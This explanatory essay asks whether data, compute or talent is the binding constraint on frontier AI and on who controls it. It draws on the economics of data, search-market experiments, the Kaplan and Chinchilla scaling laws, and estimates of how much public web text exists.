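# Data, compute or talent: which resource limits frontier AI and decides who controls it

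## The three resources and what makes one of them binding

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Building such a model takes three resources. Data is the text, images and other recorded material the model learns from. Compute is computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in large data centres, used to train, test and run the model. Talent is the researchers and engineers who decide what to try and make it work. All three are expensive, and people disagree about which is scarce enough to decide how fast AI improves and who leads. The best-known answer is the slogan "data is the new oil". Others argue for compute or talent, and the United States has already acted on the case for compute by restricting exports of AI chips to China.

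### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers feed it examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides this work into stages that use the three resources in different proportions.

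Developers begin with data. They gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can use, which takes a lot of human labour. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in this text. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

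Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. People sometimes judge the outputs, but programs can check mathematics and computer code automatically. The *International AI Safety Report* rates this stage as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, though synthetic data (training data that AI models produce) is reducing the labour.

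Running a finished model also takes compute, because every answer to a user requires some. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per question and more in training. Earlier gains in capability had come mostly from larger models and more text, but during 2025 a growing share came from post-training and from using more compute to answer each question. A lab that ran short of new text would therefore still have other ways to improve its models.

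Before a lab commits to a large training run, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Three companies make a small sample, and the figures measure dollars, not calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably lower than their share of the spending. Even so, most of the spending at all three companies went to work other than final runs. Talent and compute depend on each other in that work,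 because an idea for a better model is worth little until somebody has run it on enough chips to see whether it works.

### Data as the new oil

The slogan "Data is the new oil" is older than any of these models. According to *Data as a commodity*, by the British data protection regulator, the ICO, the British mathematician Clive Humby used it as the title of a speech to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers in 2006. The remark was about marketing, and in its early form it carried a qualification that later users tended to drop. *Halo Data* (2023), a book on the value of data, quotes a November 2006 blog post in which Michael Palmer compared data to crude oil, which has no use until someone refines it. On that reading, the ability to process data matters as much as the data itself.

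*The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017), a leading article in The Economist, turned the comparison into an argument about power. It called data "the oil of the digital era" and likened Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to Standard Oil, the American monopoly that the government broke up in the early twentieth century. The five firms had together made more than $25 billion in net profit in a single quarter. The Economist opposed breaking them up but called for a new approach to antitrust rules. It worried about their dominance in online shopping, search and advertising, where their own customers supply the data.

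Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, applied the idea to AI and to rivalry between countries. In a speech on 16 September 2018, which Gao and Wu (2018) reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, Lee said that if data was the petroleum of the AI era, China was its Saudi Arabia. China's mobile payment, meal delivery and bicycle-sharing companies had dozens of times as much data as their American counterparts, and he expected China to catch up with the United States in AI within five years. Two weeks later the Asia Society in New York gave the line its familiar wording in the title of a video, *Data Is the New Oil. And China Is the New Saudi Arabia* (2018). Lee had a stake in the industry he was praising, because he ran Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing investment firm.

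Lee was thinking of commercial applications of AI. Delivery records are the right data for software that predicts what a customer will order, but they are much less useful to a model that learns from general text. The forecast was also for parity by 2023, and in April 2026 Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) still put Chinese models some way behind the American frontier. China may well have had the data advantage that Lee described, but it did not give China the lead in general models.

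### The AI triad

Two years after Lee's speech, Ben Buchanan gave policymakers a simple way to consider data alongside the other two parts of what he called the AI triad, algorithms and computing power. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), which he wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sums up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, designed a network with about 175 billion weights, and ran it on powerful computers for days.

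GPT-3 needed all three, but that doesn't show which mattered most. Buchanan ranked them in his 2020 Foreign Affairs article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He wrote that policymakers gave enormous attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, but treated computing power as a dull commodity. Yet the United States and its allies led in advanced chips, while countries rich in data lagged. According to Majalla's reprint of the article, he suggested spending more on research and limiting exports of certain processors or the equipment that makes them. Buchanan agreed with Lee about who had the data but reached the opposite conclusion about who had the advantage.

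Buchanan argued that AI progress stops without fast chips and that a small group of allied countries could withhold them. He based the first claim on GPT-3 and on the scaling laws published in 2020, which are measured formulas linking a model's error to its size, training data and compute. Because the formulas include both data and compute, they don't by themselves show which matters more. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled entering the White House in 2021 with a small group who shared his conviction and spending 2021 and 2022 getting the export controls into place. He now considers the bet on compute validated, though he is judging a policy he helped make.

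Later writers usually name talent where Buchanan named algorithms, since people devise algorithms. The change matters because every lab can use a published algorithm at once, while a researcher normally works for one employer at a time.

### What it means for a resource to bind

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, writes in *The Weakest Link* that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input", and adds energy to the list of inputs. Economists use the more exact term "binding constraint" for an input whose increase would raise output, while more of the other inputs would add little.

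Take a lab whose researchers can write 60 experiments a month and whose chips can run 100. The lab completes 60. If it doubles its chips it can run 200 and still completes 60, because nobody has written the other 140. If it hires enough people to write 90, it completes 90. Should it go on hiring until its staff can write 120, it completes only 100, and from then on chips are the constraint. In symbols:

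completed experiments = min(experiments written, experiments the chips can run)

A resource can therefore be indispensable and very expensive without being binding. The lab in the example could do nothing without its chips, and they may cost more than its whole payroll, but for now more chips would add nothing. Spending alone therefore doesn't identify the binding resource. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve users. Compute was the largest expense on this estimate, but the figures don't measure what another billion dollars of compute would have achieved compared with another billion dollars of salaries.

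In practice, inputs can also partly replace each other, which the formula doesn't allow for. Researchers with 40 idle slots could run their 60 experiments at larger scale, or have AI models write more experiments to fill the slots, so extra chips would help a little. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is near zero in the strict case of 60 experiments and 100 slots, where extra chips don't help.

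A well-run lab with idle chips would spend its next dollar on hiring, so a shortage that money can fix tends not to last. Shortages persist when money cannot relieve them quickly, for example when chip factories are already at capacity or when the text a model would need does not exist yet.

### Three questions about scarcity

Which resource is binding depends on whose output is being considered. What limits the whole field, what limits one lab relative to its rivals, and what lets a holder keep others out are separate questions, and the last is the one that concerns control. A shortage of fresh text on the open web, for instance, could slow every lab at once without giving any of them an advantage. A hospital that refuses to share its records has complete power over those records but hardly any over the frontier.

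Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the field was held back partly by the lack of a method for training models to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI recounts that several other labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training compute. So the field was short of a new idea, and ideas come from talent. They also depend on compute, since OpenAI was spending billions on research compute that same year and finding the method may have taken many trials.

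Reasoning soon stopped giving any lab an advantage over its rivals, because they had it too. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute had reasoning models by then, but the gap in compute remained. Reasoning is also a favourable example of what ideas can do, since Epoch AI notes that it improved efficiency much more than most innovations do.

OpenAI could keep the method to itself for no more than a few months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are different. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and nonrival, meaning that many people can use them at once, whereas chips are physical objects from an extremely concentrated supply chain. The power to withhold chips belongs mainly to the companies that make them and the governments that license their export. A lab can outspend its competitors on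 chips, but it cannot stop them from buying their own.

### Who argues for which resource

The strongest claims for data now come from people who invest in it or sell it. In *Investing in Protege AI*, Wolf and Steinman (2026) wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that access to data, rather than architecture or chips, increasingly constrains the best models. The same post announced that the firm was leading a $30 million investment in Protege, which supplies data to AI developers. Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, made the case at more length in the firm's newsletter, in *The world needs an AI lab — for Data*. He observes that the same model, on the same hardware, is superb at coding but breaks down on complex medical scans, and concludes that data explains the difference.

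That explains well why a model's abilities are uneven. But the comparison holds compute fixed, so it cannot show what more compute would do. Samuels also attributes the shortage to a lack of people who know how to build good datasets, rather than a lack of data as such, so much of the argument is about talent.

*Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, published by the venture firm Sequoia Capital in mid-2025, calls talent the new bottleneck. It cites pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and newer labs such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek that claim talent as their main distinction. Sequoia assumes that compute has become more abundant. That may have been true for Google and Meta, but a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute was in a different position. Sequoia also has an interest, though a less direct one than a seller of data.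 It has backed OpenAI since 2021, and Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that the firm was expected to invest in Anthropic too.

Epoch AI's analysts argue that compute is the limiting resource, because a company with a tenth as much of it probably cannot make up the difference through greater efficiency. Their claim is about which companies can compete at the frontier, while Andreessen Horowitz's is about what the best models lack, so both could be right.

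METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, according to a summary by Globaia. METR had changed its mind on this point several times and allowed that it might be missing something. Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Still, it is roughly what one would expect of a rich lab that moves its money towards whatever is scarce.

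## What economic theory says about data as a source of power

Oil gives its owner power because other people need it and can't get it without the owner's consent. The slogan "data is the new oil" implies that data works the same way, and several economists have examined the comparison in detail. Most of their models cover data that companies collect from customers, such as driving records and search clicks, so they apply to frontier AI to the extent that a lab's data is similar.

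### Oil and data compared

*Sorry, Data Is Not the New Oil* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warns that comparing data to oil encourages rules that would limit how businesses use data. In *Data as the New Oil* (2025), the Harvard economist Farronato finds the comparison apt in one respect, that both resources need refining. Edwin Drake's first oil well, drilled in Pennsylvania in 1859, soon closed because crude oil sold for too little, and oil became valuable only after decades of improvement in refining. Data has likewise gained value as algorithms and chips have improved. Data and oil otherwise differ in most of the properties that matter for power.

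| Property | Oil | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | A barrel that one buyer burns is lost to everyone else | Any number of firms can use the same records at once |
| Depletion | The quantity is fixed, and use runs it down | Use leaves data intact and people keep creating more, but old data loses relevance |
| Excludability | Owners can fence wells and lock tanks | Owners can encrypt private data, but have little control over data they have published |
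| Returns to having more | The next barrel does as much work as the last | Later records usually teach less than the first |

Data doesn't run out, but it does go stale. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, work out how fast this happens for a firm that uses data to forecast something that keeps changing, such as demand. They measure the firm's knowledge by the precision of its forecast, written Ω, which is one divided by the expected squared error. The share of that knowledge lost in each period is

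share lost = 1 − 1 / (ρ² + σ²Ω)

ρ measures how strongly this period's conditions carry over to the next, and σ² measures how much they shift by chance. Suppose ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1. A firm with a precision of 1 loses about 9 percent of its knowledge in a period, while a firm with a precision of 10 loses half. A data-rich leader therefore has to collect a great deal of data just to maintain its knowledge, and its old records protect it less than their volume suggests. The loss is slower for stable facts, such as where customers live, than for the flow of orders on a stock exchange.

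### The Jones and Tonetti model

The best-known formal treatment is by Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, which the American Economic Review published in 2020. They distinguish data from ideas. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, such as the software that steers a self-driving car, while data is information that helps to produce such instructions, such as recordings of expert drivers. In the model each firm makes its own product according to

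output = data^η × labour

The exponent η (eta) is positive but below one. Doubling a firm's labour doubles its output, while doubling its data multiplies output by 2^η. With Jones and Tonetti's main value of 0.06, 2^0.06 = 1.042, so **doubling the data adds about 4 percent to output**. They also try 0.03 and 0.12, which give about 2 and 9 percent. Greater output generates more data in turn, but a firm that gained the right to use twice as large a share of the data its industry generates would still produce only about 4.5 percent more.

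The same arithmetic applies to Kai-Fu Lee's claim that Chinese companies had dozens of times as much data as American ones. At an exponent of 0.06, fifty times as much data would add about 26 percent to output. That is a real advantage, but a rival could match it with 26 percent more labour.

Experiments support the shape of the formula better than the value of its exponent. Jones and Tonetti derived the exponent from what they call a casual guess that data earns no more than 5 percent of GDP. They also collected five estimates from image-recognition experiments, mostly from a Google study that used 10 million to 300 million images. Each doubling of the images cut the error rate by a similar percentage, less than 6 percent on average, and the Google results showed no sign of levelling off. But a fall in errors need not raise productivity in the same proportion, so Jones and Tonetti preferred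 the guess about GDP.

Data is nonrival, so several firms can use the same data at once, whereas firms that pooled their oil would still have to divide it. Tesla can learn from data collected by Uber's and Waymo's cars without leaving either company with less. If ten equal firms pooled their data, each would have about ten times as much and would produce about 15 percent more with the same staff.

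Firms that own data don't pool it, because a rival that knows more about a firm's product is more likely to replace the firm. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm which sold all its data would add 20 percentage points to its yearly risk of being displaced. The firm weighs that risk against the income from selling. Society loses much less when a firm is displaced, because the product survives under a new owner, so firms hold back more data than is good for everyone else. They also use all of their own data, whatever their customers would prefer.

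Jones and Tonetti propose giving consumers ownership of their data instead. A Tesla driver could then sell the same driving record to both Tesla and Waymo, or refuse to sell when privacy mattered more than the price. Their numerical example compares four arrangements. The last column shows welfare, including the value people place on privacy, as a share of the best possible outcome.

| Arrangement | Share of each firm's data that other firms use | Welfare relative to the best outcome |
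|---|---|---|
| Best possible allocation | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| Government bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

Consumers who own their data sell slightly too little of it, because firms with some market power pay less for data than it is worth to society. Jones and Tonetti varied the importance of data, the harm from lost privacy and the risk of displacement. Consumer ownership did better than firm ownership over most of the range they tested, and where it did worse, the gap was less than 1 percent.

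The ban reduces output so much, despite an exponent of only 0.06, because the example economy contains about 100,000 products, each with its own producer. A firm that can use everyone's data has tens of thousands of times more than a firm limited to its own, and even with this exponent that roughly doubles output. Ten frontier labs that shared all their data would be much closer to the 15 percent case. Jones and Tonetti say that their example isn't calibrated to the American economy and that it assumes every firm's data is equally useful.

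### The objection about definitions

An essay from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah, challenges that assumption. It argues that the result depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. Data is nonrival in the sense that copying it leaves the original intact. But sharing brings gains only if one firm's data is also useful to another. Economists use the term "specificity" for assets that are worth much more inside one company than outside it. If Tesla's software could not use Waymo's recordings, sharing them would bring no gain.

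The essay cites Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked people in the industry, from junior engineers to chief executives, how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor. They concluded that there was too little data to recreate Facebook, and that it was too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else. The essay also cites the bankruptcy of a subsidiary of the casino company Caesars, in which assessors valued the customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, making it the most valuable asset. But an official report expected the programme to be hard to sell because another company would struggle to absorb it.

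The essay overstates its objection when it says that the model breaks down mathematically without shared learning. Jones and Tonetti solve that case when they model a ban on data sales, and output is lower but still well defined. The objection does weaken the case for consumer ownership, which depends on large gains from sharing.

It applies less to the text that trains language models. Every lab that trains a general model can use a web page on chemistry with little adaptation. A log of how customers use one company's product is more like the casino's loyalty programme. Some of a lab's datasets are therefore worth much more to rivals than others.

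### Why nonrival data can still be out of reach

*The Economic Impact of Data* (Mandel, 2017), written for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, says that data is neither scarce nor rival and cannot be monopolised. The last point doesn't follow from the others, because an owner can often exclude people from something they could share without loss. A streaming service can show one film to a million households at once and still refuse it to anyone who hasn't paid.

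Jones and Tonetti think that large datasets are easier to withhold than ideas. An engineer who changes jobs takes ideas along, while data can stay encrypted on a company's own servers. They observe that machine learning methods are public, while each car company keeps its driving data to itself. Other labs matched OpenAI's method for training reasoning models within months, which fits this account of ideas. If OpenAI's advantage had come from a private archive of data, it would have been harder to match.

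Markets don't reliably transfer data to others either. Farronato points to a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they have less reason to pay. It is also hard to tell how much any one source contributed to an AI model trained on millions of them.

Sellers also have reason to be cautious, because data becomes less valuable to its owner once it is sold. In a presentation of their model, Farboodi and Veldkamp call data "semi-rival" for this reason. In the model, a seller loses a fraction of the knowledge in each data point it sells, which represents lost market power, privacy rules or transaction costs. The copy is as good as the original, but the seller no longer has exclusive use of the data. This is similar to the hoarding in Jones and Tonetti's model, and it explains how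 a resource that can be copied endlessly can remain inside one company.

### How a feedback loop could entrench a leader

A company can also get ahead through data its users have yet to generate. If a product improves as it learns from its users, the improvements attract more users, who generate more data. A small early lead could then grow until competitors can't catch up.

Farboodi and Veldkamp find that this happens only over part of a firm's growth. While a firm has little data, returns are increasing because more data leads to better forecasts, better products and more sales, which bring in still more data. A firm that starts with very little can therefore stay small for a long time because it sells too little to learn much. Such a firm may rationally sell at a loss to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became highly profitable.

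Returns diminish later because a forecast's error can't fall below zero, and some events are so random that no amount of data will predict them. For some values of the model's parameters, returns diminish from the start. The model can explain why some firms grow large and others stay small, but it explains little about how a dominant firm treats its rivals, because it assumes every firm is too small to influence prices.

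In an exception that matters for AI, Farboodi and Veldkamp find that data can sustain growth if it feeds research and development as well as forecasts. A forecast of next week's sales can only become so accurate, whereas a new idea can lead to further ideas.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete on price for the same customers, period after period. Each firm's product gains value as it serves more people, up to a ceiling. Suppose both products are worth 10 to a customer before any learning. The incumbent has already reached its ceiling of 14. The entrant starts at 10, but a better algorithm gives it a ceiling of 16. Its product is worse today, but it gains more from each customer it wins, so it can afford to sell below cost while it catches up. If it learns quickly enough and puts enough weight on later profits,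 it wins the market. If its ceiling were also 14, the incumbent would keep every customer for good.

The advantage a company gets from data also depends on whether its product learns across users or within users. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for everyone. A smart thermostat learns within users. It adapts to one household, which makes that household reluctant to switch but doesn't help the maker win new customers. A product that learns in both ways is the hardest to displace. New customers then have reason to join whichever product they expect others to join, even when it is free and they could leave at any time.

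In *Is knowledge power?*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright add practical reasons why the advantage from data may be weak. Customers may not care much about the feature that data improves, as with television sets that recommend programmes. Rivals may be able to copy the improvement by looking at it, or buy similar data elsewhere. A large archive may also lack the relevant data. When people suggested that Google's email and calendar data would let it beat x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email, x.ai's founder replied that Google had no relevant data, because its archives contained no negotiations between a software agent and a human.

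Rare cases favour the leader. A driver-assistance system might reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data but need far more to reach 99.99 percent, and the last few points are worth the most because lives depend on them. Each additional mile of driving then improves accuracy by less than the one before, but may still add more to what customers would pay.

Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that, because of the feedback loop, a company's power increasingly comes from shaping who will generate data in future and who will have access to it, not only from the datasets it already holds. Radsch adds that competition authorities can miss this when they examine one market at a time, using Google's search monopoly as the main example. The argument is consistent with Farboodi and Veldkamp's result that stored data becomes outdated, but it still needs evidence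 that the feedback loop is strong in practice.

### Tests in older data markets

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's own sales records to see what makes its sales forecasts better. They varied two quantities: the number of products in the data (N) and the number of time periods for which each product had been on sale (T). Statistical theory predicts that forecast errors shrink in line with

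1/√N + 1/√T

Quadrupling the length of the history should therefore halve the second term. Forecasts did improve with longer histories, but adding more products made almost no difference. A seller with years of records on an item has an advantage in forecasting that item, but gains little from having a broad catalogue. This casts some doubt on the assumption that everyone's data helps everyone else, though the evidence comes from one company and one task.

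Search is a harder test, because people have long cited Google's data as the reason nobody can compete with it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) recruited 2,354 desktop search users, 96 percent of whom mostly used Google, and tracked their searches with a browser extension. The experiment left one group alone, asked a second to make an active choice of search engine, paid a third group $10 to change their default for two days, and offered a fourth between $1 and $25 to switch for two weeks.

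When asked to pick a search engine, only 1.2 percent of Google users chose Bing. When offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent switched, and a third of those stayed after the payments ended. Many had never tried it before. Among people who accepted $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, 46 percent were still using it two months later, some because they liked it and others because they forgot to switch back.

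To measure the value of data itself, Allcott and colleagues tracked how often users clicked the top result for 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year, as searches for those terms accumulated. Click rates can change for other reasons, for example because late searchers for a news story already know most of it, so the researchers counted only the change that came from Bing reordering its results. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by roughly the same small amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

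In a strong data feedback loop, data improves the product and the improvement attracts users. In web search, both effects were weak. When researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some users, Bing lost 3.4 percentage points of market share. That loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the data were also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points. In their simulations of the American desktop market, Google's share was 88.9 percent after it shared its data with Bing. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality reduced Google's share to 75.8 percent. These results suggest that the data sharing a US court ordered in 2025 as a remedy would do little to shift market shares.

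The data estimate is the least certain part of the study. Allcott and colleagues call it speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and extends results for new search terms to common ones. The participants were also better educated and richer than the average American. Microsoft supplied the search logs, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google. The result still supports part of Radsch's argument. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine, which brings it users and therefore future data, even if a copy of its past data would do little for a competitor.

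*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides evidence from China that private data can matter a good deal. It studies facial recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. Some agencies had many more surveillance cameras than others, so their contracts gave companies access to much more video. The study compares companies before and after their contracts, and data-rich contracts with data-poor ones, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the money and the official connections. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor ones.

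Here the data was excludable, since the state decided who could use it, and the same video was useful for both police and commercial products. Government data therefore gave its recipients an advantage over rivals in one specialised kind of AI. This does not show that surveillance video would help anyone build a general language model.

### What this predicts for frontier AI

The theory suggests that how much power data gives a lab depends on the kind of data. Much of the labs' pre-training text comes from the public web, which many of them have already copied, so it gives no lab much power over another. Most of this text also did not come from the feedback loop, because it existed before any lab had customers.

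A lab's records of how people use its model are private, and they can grow with the lab's success. If each person's corrections improve the model for everyone, a lab with many users could pull ahead as Google Maps did. If the corrections mainly teach the model each user's own preferences, they help the lab keep those users but do little else. The lead is also weaker if a rival can pay experts to produce equivalent examples or can learn from the leader's published answers. Some of this data is used in research on the next model, and in that case Farboodi and Veldkamp's limit on growth no longer holds. If users owned their records, they could sell the same ones to several labs, which would matter most where usage data does the most to improve the model and attract more users.

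The size of the advantage depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.06, a lab with ten times its rival's data produces 15 percent more from the same labour. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates between 0.07 and 0.35 for how fast errors fall with more data in speech recognition, translation and image classification. If productivity rose as fast as errors fell, an exponent of 0.35 would let the lab with ten times the data produce more than twice as much as its rival. Economic theory can't determine which exponent is right for language models, whose returns to data also diminish, or how much compute a lab needs before extra data is useful, but training experiments can measure both.

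## Training experiments and the supply of human-written data

Researchers measure how much additional data and compute improve language models by training hundreds of small models and recording how well each one predicts text. The formulas they fit to these results also give a rough estimate of how much text is needed to train a frontier model, and other researchers have compared that estimate with the amount of text people have put online.

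### How a scaling experiment works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers grade it by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p were always 10 percent, the loss would be 2.3, and if it were always 20 percent, the loss would be 1.6. Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training, so a model can't do well by memorising.

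In a scaling experiment, a team trains many models by the same method while varying the number of weights, also called parameters (N), and the number of training tokens (D). It fits a curve to the losses and extends the curve to models that would cost too much to train just to see what happens. The compute (C) that each run needs follows from the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations.

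### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The first large study of this kind was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Loss followed a power law, so each doubling of a given input multiplied the loss by the same factor. When nothing else was in short supply, the loss fell by about 6 percent with each doubling of the text, 5 percent with each doubling of the model's size, and 3 percent with each doubling of the compute. The trend held up to the largest sizes they tried.

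Kaplan and colleagues then concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into larger models. By their estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute required only about 3.5 times as much text. If they had been right, the supply of text would hardly have mattered for years. Developers followed their advice and built ever larger models, but trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

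Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that conclusion. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways. They trained models of fixed size on varying amounts of text, they fixed the compute and looked for the model size with the lowest loss, and they fitted one formula to all the runs:

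loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, because no model can predict language perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the runs. All three methods indicated that model size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion.

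DeepMind tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
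| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of Chinchilla's advantage at predicting text could come from test passages that leaked into its larger training set, so they put more weight on results from tests such as MMLU.

The two teams disagreed partly because they trained their models differently. Training algorithms usually make large corrections to the weights at the start and small ones at the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule of corrections for every run and took its results for smaller amounts of text from the middle of long runs, before the corrections had become small. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of how the best balance shifts as budgets grow. Kaplan's models were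 also much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers have since moved away from it. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with many users also pays for every answer. Small models are cheaper to run, so the company may train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, which developers call overtraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 210 tokens per parameter for the version with 70 billion parameters and almost 1,900 for the version with 8 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind study, reports that other teams also found that model size and training text should grow together, but that the best ratio is lower for high-quality text.

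### How much text a frontier run needs

The rule of 20 turns a compute budget into an amount of text. If D is 20 times N, then N is D/20 and the compute is 6 × D²/20. Solving for D gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 5.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion. A hundredfold rise in compute requires only ten times as much text, because the rest of the increase goes into a larger model.

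| Training compute | Text at 20 tokens per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.8 trillion tokens | 290 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 41 trillion tokens | 2 trillion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 trillion tokens | 2.9 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 410 trillion tokens | 20 trillion |

The second row shows the largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, which was for Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025. The 41 trillion tokens are a rough upper estimate of the text it would have needed under the rule, because Grok 4 is a reasoning model and part of its compute went into reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up new text in the same way. Other labs rarely publish their compute, and larger runs probably exist by now. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold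 a year since 2020. At that rate, the rule implies that demand for text grows about 2.2-fold a year.

The formula also shows that the value of extra text depends on compute, because training on each token takes compute in proportion to the size of the model. A lab with 10^25 FLOP that doubled its text would have to halve its model to train on all of it once, and by the rule it would end up with a worse model. More text of the same quality is therefore worth little to a lab that already has the right amount for its compute, unless it also gets more chips. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs only about a third as much text, so if public text runs short, the labs with the most compute will run into the shortage first.

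### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it substantially in June 2024. The revision starts with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

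Epoch AI first reduced this raw figure because much of the web is spam, duplicates or text too poor to help. It judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of what remains after removing duplicates, which leaves between 50 trillion and 200 trillion tokens. It then raised the figure because a model can train on the same text several times, though later passes help less. The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

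Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first extended the growth of notable models' training sets, which had grown about 2.4-fold a year. The largest held roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and at that pace would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. The second applied the rule of 20 to forecasts of training compute. Combining the two, they forecast that a single run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers overtrained their models fivefold, this would happen about a year earlier.

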